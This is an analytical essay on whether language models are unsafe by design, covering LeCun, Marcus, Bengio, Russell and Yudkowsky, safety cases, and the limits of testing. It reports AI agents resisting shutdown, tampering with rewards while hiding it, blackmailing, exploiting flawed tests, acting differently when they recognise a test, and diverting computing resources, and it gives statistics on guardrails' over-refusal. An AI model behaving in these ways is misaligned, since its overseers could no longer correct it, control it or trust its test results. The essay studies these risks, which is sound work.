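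Developers also add checks outside the model. LeCun told Manyika that some systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose the best, and that computers can test programs and proofs by running them. He considers such systems "no longer pure LLMs". That definition is fair, but it excludes many of the most capable products from the class. In his 2024 slide, he wrote that the problem was not fixable "without a major redesign", but he did not say there whether adding a checker would count as one.

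However, models do not automatically recover from mistakes. Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models long tasks made of simple steps and found that they made more mistakes when the preceding text contained their own mistakes. In the formula, e rose after each error, which is worse than LeCun assumed. Larger models had the same problem, but models trained to reason before answering largely avoided it.

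The best evidence on long tasks comes from METR, which measures what AI agents can do. It gives agents tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes a skilled person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. METR put this at three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer.

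An agent may write tens of thousands of tokens during a task of that length. Under LeCun's formula, it would need an e of about 0.00007 to succeed half the time over 10,000 tokens. Either e has fallen far below 0.001 or agents are correcting their errors, and METR's figures do not show which.

The exponential form of LeCun's formula may still hold. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fitted METR's earlier results fairly well. If that pattern holds for an agent with a 16-hour horizon, the agent would succeed 99.9% of the time only on tasks of up to about 83 seconds. Small risks do compound, as LeCun said, and a horizon measured at 50% success doesn't show that an agent is reliable enough for work that needs near-certainty. But developers reduced the failure rate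 per minute more than 250-fold between the two models, while keeping next-token prediction and adding training in reasoning, tools and checks. A hazard that follows from next-token prediction itself should have been harder to reduce.

### After a harmful beginning

The idea of an unrecoverable error also applies to safety. Most texts that begin to answer a question go on to answer it, so a model trained to continue text might be expected to finish a harmful answer once it had started one. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) found that safety training had mainly changed the first few tokens of the tested models' replies, and that the models often continued replies that already had a harmful opening.

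The researchers then fine-tuned a model on examples in which a reply begins badly and turns into a refusal. The model became more likely to stop partway and better at resisting several common kinds of attack. In effect, this increased r. The weakness therefore came at least partly from how developers had done the fine-tuning. The remedy was also fine-tuning, though, and it made the model more likely to stop without requiring it to.

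### Marcus and the guardrails

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of neural networks, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *Trump asks the impossible of Anthropic* (June 2026), he wrote that next-token predictors "simply aren't built for safety". He cites an observation he and Katie Conrad made in January 2024 that guardrails, the measures that stop a model from giving harmful answers, must be neither too strict nor too lax, and that none had yet achieved this effectively. He considers this still true, calls it a problem with generative AI rather than with one company, and wants society to curtail language models until someone finds a better technology.

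A stricter guardrail stops more dangerous requests but also refuses more harmless ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are dangerous. A strict guardrail that stops 99% of the dangerous requests and wrongly refuses 2% of the others lets 10 dangerous requests through and refuses 19,980 harmless ones. A lax guardrail that stops 80% and wrongly refuses 0.1% lets 200 dangerous requests through and refuses 999 harmless ones.

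Marcus infers danger from unreliability here, which is partly justified. A guardrail exists to prevent harm, so its failures bear directly on safety, unlike a chatbot's spelling mistakes. But he still has to show how much harm follows when a request gets through, because 10 failures in a million requests could be catastrophic or minor. The harm depends on what the model knows and what the person could have found elsewhere.

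Marcus also moves from a claim about existing models, that no guardrail has worked well so far, to a claim about what developers can achieve with any next-token predictor. The trade-off he describes does not obviously come from next-token prediction. A toxicology student and a poisoner may ask the same question in the same words, and a librarian who doesn't know their intentions would also risk refusing the student or helping the poisoner. Any system that answers strangers' questions faces this difficulty, whatever its architecture. To make the claim specific to language models, Marcus would need to show that they handle the trade-off worse than other systems with equal knowledge. As a remedy, he prefers combining neural networks with explicit symbolic rules, which The Decoder describes as a way to achieve robustness and reliability.

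### Unsafe, but too limited for catastrophe

LeCun considers language models unsafe, but he is not afraid of them. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and that he blames the year's incidents with runaway agents on poor oversight and badly built test environments. In June 2026, according to Xataka's *Yann LeCun, padrino de la IA*, he mocked Anthropic and others for treating AI as intrinsically dangerous, and likened blocking such a tool to medieval obscurantism.

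These positions are compatible because a hazard can be built into a machine and still have a limited reach. A circular saw without a guard can take off its user's hand, but it can't destroy a city. LeCun thinks that language models lack built-in constraints but also lack the ability to do anything on a vast scale. According to The Decoder's summary, he reasons that danger arises only when systems become autonomous, and that language models pose no existential threat at present because they cannot truly plan. He gave the same reason in Paris in September 2026. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026) quotes him as saying that language models have very limited capabilities and are not a viable path to human-like intelligence.

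He does expect machines to surpass people eventually, but with a different architecture that has limits built in. His reassurance therefore covers those machines and weak systems without constraints. It does not cover a language model that becomes strong, because he thinks this will not happen. In a December 2025 interview, The Information Bottleneck's *EP20*, he said of the plan to reach superintelligence by giving language models more data and more human coaching, "It's just never going to work."

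If that forecast is wrong, his own argument becomes a reason for alarm, because powerful systems would then exist with no built-in constraints. METR's results bear on the forecast as well as on his formula. Completing 16 hours of a programmer's work is far from threatening humanity, and it may not require the kind of planning he has in mind. But agents used to lose their way within minutes, so "too limited" is a weaker defence than it was. According to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), LeCun said in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity and mostly reproduces what people already know. He made an exception for mathematics and software development, and METR's longest measured tasks come largely from software.

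LeCun's confidence that AI will not cause human extinction does not rule out smaller disasters. An agent with the right access could empty a pension fund or shut down a hospital's computers without superhuman intelligence. In March 2024 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that the concentration of power through companies' closed AI systems was a bigger danger than everything else. This helps explain why he objects so strongly when companies withhold language models, even though he considers them unsafe.

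### The comparison with jet engines

LeCun has often compared AI with the jet engine, which engineers made safe through decades of refinement. 박 reports that he said in Seoul that developing AI under proper safety standards is safer than building jets. He also said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers.

The comparison with jet engines is hard to reconcile with LeCun's claim that language models are unsafe as a class. No principle of physics guarantees that a jet engine will not fail. Engineers studied each failure and changed the materials and inspections until failures were rare enough that passengers stopped thinking about them. If an engine can become acceptably safe without a guarantee, the lack of one cannot by itself make language models unsafe. And if fine-tuning can prevent dangerous answers, it achieves what LeCun says only design can.

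He could reconcile the two remarks by saying that fine-tuning protects ordinary users but determined attackers can still get past it. Calling language models intrinsically unsafe would then mean that their safety isn't guaranteed. This is probably true, but it doesn't show that the risk is unacceptable in every use.

A better answer is that refinement works on engines for reasons that do not carry over to language models. An engine that runs well at two temperatures will usually run well at the temperatures in between, so a limited number of tests can cover a wide range of conditions. This is less true of language models. LeCun told Manyika that a system can seem brilliant and then miss a basic notion because it was not trained on that particular version of the question. Attackers also search for a model's weak points, whereas the weather an engine runs in is not chosen to make it fail.

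LeCun could also point out that aircraft engineers limited the harm from failures as well as reducing their number. They built engine casings to contain a broken fan blade, and they designed twin-engined airliners to keep flying on one engine. A language model has no comparable protection of its own. But an engine casing is separate from the blade it contains, and a company can likewise put limits around a model, such as a cap on the payments that an agent may make. This answer therefore supports a claim about bare models more than one about the products that contain them.

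Measurement can partly settle which comparison fits better. If each round of refinement makes successful attacks many times rarer or harder, language models are becoming safer the way jet engines did. If developers keep blocking known prompts but attackers find new ones about as easily as before, LeCun has good reason to want a different design.

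## The claim that current training produces goals nobody chose

LeCun considers language models unsafe but too limited to cause a catastrophe. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, thinks the danger comes from how developers train them and grows as they become more capable. In his view, training leaves a model acting on goals that nobody gave it, and a more capable model pursues those goals more effectively. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes a related argument about machines of every kind. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make another about machines far more capable than today's.

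### Imitation, reward and survival

Bengio set out his explanation in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* on 11 September 2026, after several incidents in which agents escaped from tests and attacked other computers. He offers it as a set of hypotheses. When he writes that a system "seeks" something, he means it behaves as if it were pursuing whatever its training rewarded, much as people say a plant seeks sunlight. The argument doesn't depend on whether models are conscious.

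The process begins with imitation. People with goals wrote the text that models learn from, and a model can predict that text well only if it captures how such people behave. If a character in a story learns that someone plans to kill him, the next page probably describes an attempt to escape. A model continuing a text about an AI system that faces replacement may likewise produce a plan for the system to avoid it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) add in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a model learns to imitate many kinds of people, and that its input determines which kind it imitates. Developers cannot foresee every input, so they cannot be sure which kind of person a model will imitate.

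Reinforcement learning comes next, and it strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward, whether or not the developer wanted it. A model can win approval from the people who rate its answers by flattering or deceiving them, so training on their approval can strengthen flattery and deception. Bengio's most familiar example is the flattering chatbot.

A reward can produce the wrong goal in two ways. In goal misspecification, the reward leaves out something that people care about. King Midas made this mistake when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right, but the system learns a different goal that earned the same reward in training. Bengio and his co-authors describe a video-game agent rewarded only for collecting a coin, which was normally at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to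 the end.

Self-preservation arises as an instrumental goal, one that an agent pursues because it helps to achieve another. A switched-off agent cannot finish its task, and money, information and access to computers help with almost any task. Bengio therefore expects training on many different goals to favour survival and control, even though no developer rewards them for their own sake. Imitating human writing may reinforce both, because they are so common in it.

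Developers could add a rule against harmful methods, but Bengio doubts that it would work. According to Talking Points Memo, he argues that a precise goal usually prevails over a vague one. For example, an agent can easily check whether it has won a game, but what counts as cheating is open to interpretation.

The 2025 paper takes the argument furthest with what it calls reward tampering. A trainer can teach a bear cub tricks by giving it fish, but a grown bear can take the fish. Likewise, an AI system's reward is a number in a computer's memory, and an agent that could change the number could get a high reward without doing what people asked. People would stop the agent if they noticed, so the plan with the highest long-term reward includes hiding the tampering and preventing a shutdown.

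Bengio and his co-authors cite a proof that, under mild assumptions, the best possible policy for maximising reward works this way. But as they acknowledge, training finds only approximate solutions, so the proof does not show that a trained model will pursue reward at all. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, which compares hypotheses about the goals of future agents, points out that people and organisations rarely end up pursuing reinforcement itself, and gives drug addiction as the closest human parallel.

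### Implicit agency

LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded to develop safer AI, calls the product of this process implicit agency. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* defines the term as goal-directed behaviour that the designers did not explicitly specify. Explicit agency comes from something engineers add openly, such as a program that keeps prompting the model until it finishes a task. Anyone with access to the program can read and remove it. Implicit agency is in the model's weights, where it is much harder to find. LawZero thinks that imitation introduces it, and that reinforcement learning strengthens it by turning a predictor of many people's writing into something more like a single, consistent agent.

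LawZero applies the term to flattery, to blackmail in laboratory tests, and to an agent at Alibaba that reportedly diverted the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. It is unclear whether these behaviours share a cause. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues "posit" that implicit agency is the root cause, and LawZero concedes that the experiments did not always trace the behaviour to a particular source. Researchers could separate the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning by testing the same model before and after reinforcement learning, or by training a model on text with stories about survival removed. If that model resisted shutdown as often as one trained on the full text, imitation of those stories would be an unlikely cause.

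LawZero concludes that developers cannot patch the problem, because training hardwires the drive into the model. But in one of its own examples, a contrived test in which several companies' models resorted to blackmail, a Claude model stopped after being told to put ethical principles first. The instruction might fail in another setting, but a drive that an instruction can suppress is not hardwired in a strong sense. LawZero's preferred remedy is Scientist AI, a system designed to have no goals.

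Bengio's collaborators differ on how dangerous imitation is. Michael Cohen, a co-author of both papers, also wrote *Imitation Learning Is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) with Marcus Hutter. They argue that a system that only imitates people would probably not cause human extinction. If they are right, most of the catastrophic risk comes from reinforcement learning, and Bengio's argument is much weaker for a base model than for an agent.

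### When competence adds to the danger

Bengio and his co-authors rely on Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They illustrate it with a story, probably untrue, about a nail factory. When managers set a quota for the number of nails, the workers made tiny, useless ones, and when the quota was by weight, they made huge, useless ones. Pursuing a measure often helps at first, but beyond some point the score keeps rising while the real results get worse.

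Suppose a coding agent writes several programs and submits the one that scores highest on an automatic test. One program in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the test and gets a perfect score, which no other program achieves. An agent that writes 10 programs has about a 1% chance of finding such an exploit (1 − 0.999^10). An agent that writes 5,000 follows the same rule more effectively, because it has more programs to choose from, and its chance of finding an exploit is about 99%.

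This is why Bengio does not expect progress to solve the problem, as it might if models were merely unreliable. But the example depends on the flaw in the test. If the developers fix the test so that exploits score zero, the extra search finds only better programs. Competence adds to the danger only if agents find flaws that developers have missed. Bengio and his co-authors think agents will, because nobody can list every unacceptable action in advance. They do not demand zero risk. Aviation regulators accept a chance of catastrophe below one in a billion flight hours, but nobody can yet measure the risk from AI nearly that precisely.

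In the abstract for a lecture, *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio writes that researchers observe more deception and self-preservation as models improve at reasoning and planning. His mechanism predicts this increase, but it could also happen because researchers now look harder for such behaviour and give models more opportunities for it.

### Russell and the fixed objective

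Russell criticises what he calls the standard model of AI, which predates language models. In this model, people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. This works for chess, where winning is the whole objective and the program can only move pieces. Elsewhere, people cannot write down everything they care about, and nothing in an incomplete objective stops the machine from damaging whatever they left out. With language models, developers also do not know what objectives, if any, the training has produced.

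Russell described the problem in a 2019 online debate with LeCun and Bengio, which Parlons Futur reproduces. He imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. If a person might switch the robot off, and the robot can prevent this by disabling that person, then its best plan for fetching coffee includes disabling them, even if it has no hatred or survival instinct. LeCun answered that people clever enough to build such a machine would not be foolish enough to give it that objective without safeguards, and that they could build a second AI to disable the first. His first answer works only if the designers think of the right safeguards, which Russell doubts.

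Russell would instead build machines that are uncertain about what people want. Wladawsky-Berger (2022) quotes his prediction that such machines "will accept correction" and allow people to switch them off. Suppose a robot estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it lets the owner, who knows whether the action is good or bad, stop a bad one, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the robot does better by not disabling its off switch.

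The robot loses its reason to defer if it becomes certain that the action is good, because it then expects to gain nothing from the owner's veto. Russell predicts that the machines will always defer to people, however intelligent they become. That is true only if they remain uncertain wherever they might be wrong, and a machine that was confidently mistaken about people's wishes would be as dangerous as one with a fixed objective. Russell (2019) acknowledged in the New York Times that the approach needed a lot of research, perhaps a decade's worth.

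Russell summarises his position in a contrast that became the title of a London Futurists interview, *Don't try to make AI safe; instead, make safe AI*. Making AI safe means building a powerful system and then trying to remove its dangerous behaviour, whereas making safe AI means starting from a design that gives people good reason to expect safe behaviour. The second is clearly better if such a design is available and does the job. But engineers made the RBMK reactor much safer after they had built it, so building a system first does not mean that later repairs must fail. Russell also needs the argument that nobody can specify a complete objective.

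### Yudkowsky and Soares on superintelligence

The most extreme claim comes from Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, it will kill everyone. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* describes this superintelligence as smarter than humans at everything.

Proponents of this claim start from the fact that developers cannot read a model's goals from its weights, and argue that training selects for useful behaviour without ensuring that the system wants what its trainers want. Soares explained this on the Clearer Thinking podcast with an analogy to evolution. A taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat healthily, but it leads people to eat junk food now that they have invented it. A small mismatch became a large one when technology gave people new options, and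 Soares expects something similar to happen to the helpfulness of today's AI.

A superintelligence would have far more new options. Prometheus Root's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the book's prediction that such machines would have "weird, strange, alien preferences" rather than a hatred of people. Satisfying those preferences as fully as possible would take resources that people need to live. Yudkowsky and Soares add that humanity would not get a second attempt, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals would prevent anyone from correcting it.

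They do not claim that a safe superintelligence is impossible. Their forecast is partly about what people will do. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, cites an April 2022 post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, in which Yudkowsky wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard".

### Which systems each argument covers

| | Bengio | Russell | Yudkowsky and Soares |
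|---|---|---|---|
| **Class** | Models that developers train by imitation and reinforcement learning | Machines that optimise a fixed or unknown objective | Any superintelligence built with methods like today's |
| **Strength** | Misbehaviour is likely to worsen; the chance of catastrophe is unknown | The design is wrong, and more dangerous in abler machines | Human extinction is close to certain |
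| **Conditions for catastrophe** | Wrong goals, great ability and enough access to act | An incomplete objective and the power to pursue it widely | Superintelligence, and no major advance in alignment first |
| **Present models** | Covered for lesser harms, such as flattery and cheating | Covered in principle, but with limited reach | Not covered |

Only Bengio says much about the models people use now. He is also the most open to the possibility of a fix, writing that the outcome "is not inevitable" and that a different training framework could prevent it. In the 2025 paper, he and his co-authors call for precaution because the possible harm is extreme and nobody knows how likely it is. This argument can justify caution without showing that catastrophe is probable. In an interview with the World Economic Forum (2026), he compared training an AI to raising a baby tiger without knowing whether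 the adult will be friendly.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on a kind of machine nobody has built, so failures in existing models support it only indirectly. Someone could consistently accept Bengio's account of today's agents but reject the book's forecast, or accept the forecast and still consider today's chatbots acceptably safe.

### From unchosen goals to dangerous ones

The claim that nobody chose the goals is debatable. Breunig (2026), in *Who Taught the Models to Do That?*, points out that companies deliberately train agents to be persistent and proactive, and cites an OpenAI job advertisement that uses both words. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, goes further in The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*, arguing that a system has no purposes apart from the specifications, incentives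 and tests its developers chose. Bengio agrees that developers are accountable for the path they have chosen.

Both descriptions can be accurate. A company may choose to make an agent persistent without choosing that it should persist in bypassing a security barrier. Breunig's account fits the phrase "unsafe by design" better than Bengio's does, because it traces the hazard to a feature that developers wanted. It also suggests an easier remedy, since developers could train agents to give up sooner, though this would make them somewhat less useful.

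Unchosen goals are not necessarily dangerous. The video-game agent that ran past the coin had an unintended goal and harmed nobody. Human writing contains kindness and honesty as well as ambition, and LawZero accepts that models absorb good goals along with bad ones. *AI Goals Forecast* lists the developers' intended goals among the possible results of training, because an agent with those goals would also earn high rewards. A goal that someone chose can still be dangerous, since a criminal can deliberately give an agent a harmful task.

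The argument therefore depends on instrumental goals to show why unchosen goals would be dangerous. Instrumental goals matter more in some systems than in others. Suppose an agent's operators have a 0.1% chance of switching it off on any given day. If its task takes an hour, its chance of being interrupted is about 1 in 24,000, so it would gain almost nothing by disabling the switch. If the task takes a year, the chance is about 31%. The writer Benjamin Todd similarly expects self-preservation to emerge from training on broad, long-term goals, and considers it a much less serious problem in chatbots. An agent that gives weight to obeying its operators would have a reason to leave the switch alone even on a long task.

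This calculation does not cover self-preservation that a model copies from human writing. That kind could appear in a short conversation, and it need not grow with the length of the task or form part of a coherent plan. Bengio's two routes to self-preservation would therefore lead to different behaviour, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

### Objections to the book and its authors' replies

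Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, considers animal breeding a closer analogy to AI training than natural selection, because breeders choose the traits they want and check each generation, while evolution has no aim. He thinks people carefully bred for friendliness would probably remain friendly even if their abilities were well beyond those of people today. Soares's junk-food analogy suggests the reply that breeders can select only for behaviour they can observe, and a superintelligence would have options that no earlier generation had. This is a reason to distrust training that works like breeding, but it doesn't make failure nearly certain.

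The philosophers Will MacAskill and Joe Carlsmith question how closely an AI's goals must match our own. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists both among the critics of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. MacAskill objects that an AI can be imperfectly aligned without being catastrophically misaligned. Carlsmith argues that an AI with alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. It might have strange tastes but also be firmly disposed against seizing power. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a small difference becomes enormous once a superintelligence pursues its preferences to the limit. That answer assumes the superintelligence would pursue them that far, which is part of what Carlsmith disputes.

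Clara Collier, reviewing the book in *Asterisk*, objected that its argument relies on a sudden leap in ability, because if progress is gradual, developers can learn from the failures of weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that however slowly ability grows, developers can run their tests only on AIs that cannot overpower humanity, which differ from AIs that can. *Contra Collier on IABIED* also defends the book against her review. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that testing is limited in this way, but engineers often have to predict how a system will behave in conditions they cannot safely reproduce, and experience with similar systems improves their predictions.

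Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book offers parables and theory instead of evidence. Their title points to a serious difficulty in testing the book's argument. If a model misbehaves, supporters can count this in the book's favour, and if it behaves well, they can say, as Soares does, that its helpfulness probably won't last. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the final outcome as much easier to predict than the path to it. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) calls the loss of control the "one easy call" in their argument. Physicists can similarly predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water without tracking each molecule, but their prediction is based on many observations of melting ice, and nobody has yet observed a superintelligence.

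Bengio's claim is easier to test because it covers models that already exist. He suggests that misbehaviour could become more severe as models become more capable, unless developers change how they train the most advanced ones. His claim would be weakened if several generations of models, trained in the same way and given the same access to tools, became more capable but cheated and deceived less in tests they could not recognise as tests.

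## The claim that language models cannot be shown to be safe

LeCun, Bengio and Yudkowsky each describe a mechanism that could make AI systems harmful. Many safety engineers argue that the way developers build language models makes it impossible to produce the evidence that other industries require before people rely on a dangerous machine. This argument doesn't depend on any particular mechanism of harm.

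### Two meanings of "unsafe"

People call a lift unsafe, and a building manager will close it, if its cable has frayed or its inspection certificate has expired. A frayed cable makes the lift dangerous, but an expired certificate means only that nobody has checked it lately, and the cable may be sound.

Like the unchecked lift, a language model may not have been shown to be either safe or dangerous in a given job. A company can then use the model if critics have to prove that it is dangerous, but must wait if the developer has to prove that it is safe.

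Aviation and nuclear regulators put this burden of proof on the maker, largely for practical reasons. A regulator who waited for proof of danger would often get it from an accident, and nobody can undo a reactor accident. Serious accidents are also so rare in these industries that several years without one is weak evidence of safety. The maker knows the design best and can gather evidence about it most easily.

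This policy delays useful machines. The National Academies warn that tolerating too little risk holds back innovation, and note that the Wright brothers accepted more risk than people accept from flying today. But the brothers were mostly risking their own lives, while an AI developer's products also put customers and strangers at risk.

The claim that nobody can show a language model to be safe is weaker than the claim that the model is dangerous, and could be true of a model that never harms anyone. One convincing demonstration that a model is safe for one use would refute the broadest version of the claim.

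### What a safety case contains

In many industries, the maker must show that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It does this with a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal method to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. It has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

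The engineers who write a safety case describe what the system will do and where, list the hazards, estimate the risk from each, and state what level of risk is acceptable. They explain how the design brings the risk below that level, linking each claim to its evidence so that critics can challenge any link. They start during design and revise the document until the system is retired.

Suppose a company wants an agent to pay its suppliers. The main claim might be that wrong payments will cost less than $5,000 a year. One hazard is a payment to a stranger. The company could argue that its bank refuses to pay any account missing from an approved list, that only two managers can change the list, and that the agent cannot use their logins. Its evidence would include the bank's settings and a record of failed attempts to bypass them, and very little of it would concern the model.

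*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) asks developers to explain why a system is "safe enough", meaning that it poses no unacceptable risk. A safety case therefore doesn't have to show that the system is perfectly safe.

Feakins and colleagues want developers to use this method properly, so it would be wrong to cite them for the view that it cannot be applied to AI. They complain that developers and AI researchers have borrowed the name and left out much of the substance. In one framework, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. If the evidence were that a model had failed fifty hacking tasks, for example, somebody would still have to explain why it could not succeed at others.

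They also object that most of this work considers only whether to release a finished model. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that tests are only one part of the case for their safety. A developer who can't point to such decisions may end up with what engineers call paper safety, a document that merely confirms what the company had already decided.

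### Specification, traceability and limits

Language models lack much of the usual material for a safety case. Engineers who write critical aircraft software begin with written requirements. Under the aviation standard DO-178C, they trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They also trace the code back to the requirements, so that an inspector can find out what a given piece of code is for.

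Developers of a language model can write a requirement such as "never reveal a customer's password", but training adjusts billions of weights together, and developers cannot identify the ones that carry out the requirement. The National Academies consider it impossible to find gaps and errors by inspecting the inside of a large network, and say that existing methods for checking software are not generally compatible with systems that nobody built from a specification.

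Another difficulty is that testers can try only a negligible share of the possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens. Ordinary software can also have a huge number of possible inputs, but engineers can often show from the code that it handles millions of them in the same way. The National Academies point out that, for learned systems, it is hard even to define which inputs the training data cover. This is harder still for general-purpose models, because developers intend them for an almost endless range of subjects.

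Heidy Khlaaf, who worked on the assurance of safety-critical software before she turned to AI, proposed a partial remedy in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). She argued that AI developers confuse safety with alignment and should borrow the "operational design domain" from self-driving cars, a description of the conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as dry motorways in daylight. Engineers need stated conditions to look for hazards, so they cannot do this for a product whose maker says it is for anything.

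The National Academies compare the 5% error rate that counts as excellent on ImageNet, a well-known test of image recognition, with the failure rate of less than one in a billion required of critical subsystems in other industries. They call the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because a car's camera takes many pictures of the same pedestrian and most misread pictures do not cause accidents. But even a much smaller gap would be too large for testing to close.

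The National Academies are discussing machine learning in general, and they want engineers to design systems that allow for its uncertainty. If the lack of a specification were enough to rule out language models, it would also rule out the learned pedestrian detectors in many cars with automatic braking. The argument therefore applies to more systems than the people making it sometimes intend. It applies especially strongly to language models because people use them for so many purposes.

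### How much testing can prove

Developers might hope that enough tests could replace a specification. Suppose a system fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent. The chance that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/n, because a system with a higher rate would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time. For 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound is 0.1%, which would mean a million failures in a billion uses.

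| Tests, all clean | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A model that passes 3,000 tests without a failure may have a failure rate of zero, but the tests cannot show that it does.

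Language models are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because developers can run many copies at once. At 1,000 tests a second, three billion tests would take about 35 days. But somebody must decide whether each answer was harmful, and a person who took a minute over each would need more than 5,000 years. An automatic judge would be fast enough, but it would have to miss almost no harmful answers, and showing this would require another enormous test. Strictly speaking, developers would also have to start again whenever they changed the model.

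Two papers from 1993 drew the same lesson for ordinary software. One of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli, considered programs that must fail no more than about once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, one computer would have to run without failure for about 340,000 years to show that a program meets this standard. Engineers sometimes have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine the outputs by voting. Butler and Finelli argued that the reliability calculation then assumes that the versions fail independently, which nobody can test to the necessary precision either.

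In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that an observer who has seen a program run for a thousand hours without failing, and knows nothing else about it, should give it only about an even chance of running for another thousand without failing. They concluded that other evidence, such as the quality of the development process, could strengthen the case for a program's dependability only modestly.

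These results apply to all software that must almost never fail, including the software in airliners, so they cannot by themselves show that language models are worse. Aviation authorities inspect how engineers specified, wrote and checked a program instead of requiring tests to show a failure rate of one in a billion, and they can also point to decades of flights. The case against language models needs both arguments: testing cannot establish very low failure rates, and the evidence that normally makes up for this is largely missing.

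### When the tests stop resembling use

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are a random sample of what the system will meet in use. Attackers break this assumption because they choose their inputs. Suppose one request in a billion produces a dangerous answer. Customers who together send a million ordinary requests a day would get such an answer about once every three years. An attacker who finds a request that produces one can send it repeatedly and share it with others.

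Ordinary use also changes. A developer may test a chatbot on last year's questions, then connect it to email or sell it in a new country. The test results still hold for the old use but may not hold for the new one.

A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test, as researchers have observed in some current models. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests, but 2,700 of them were recognisable as tests from the input and it behaved unusually well in those. Only the other 300 are then evidence of its ordinary behaviour, so the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. If every test was recognisable, the tests give no upper bound. The testers usually won't know which case applies.

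Car regulators faced a simpler version of this problem when Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions during official tests. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Developers of language models can also examine real use, but any harm they find there has already happened. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise tests, and to set levels at which they would stop. This requires a reliable sign of recognition, but a model could recognise a test and behave differently without showing it in its written reasoning.

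### What mathematical guarantees cover

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for calculating a minimum probability that a model will give a harmful answer to a prompt, instead of just counting failures. It treats all the possible answers as a tree that branches at each token, where the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its branch. A program searches the branches most likely to lead to harm, guided by differences inside the model between harmful and harmless answers, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. The true probability of harm must be at least this total, because the unexplored branches can only add to it.

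Researchers asked a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B, for the best ways to rob a bank. At one setting of the model's randomness, ordinary sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens found no harmful answers, which left an upper bound of 10% on the probability of one. With the same budget, the tree search proved that the probability was at least about one in 750,000. In another experiment, the search found an unlikely token that led to harmful answers whenever the model produced it. A tester who only sampled answers would probably never have seen that token.

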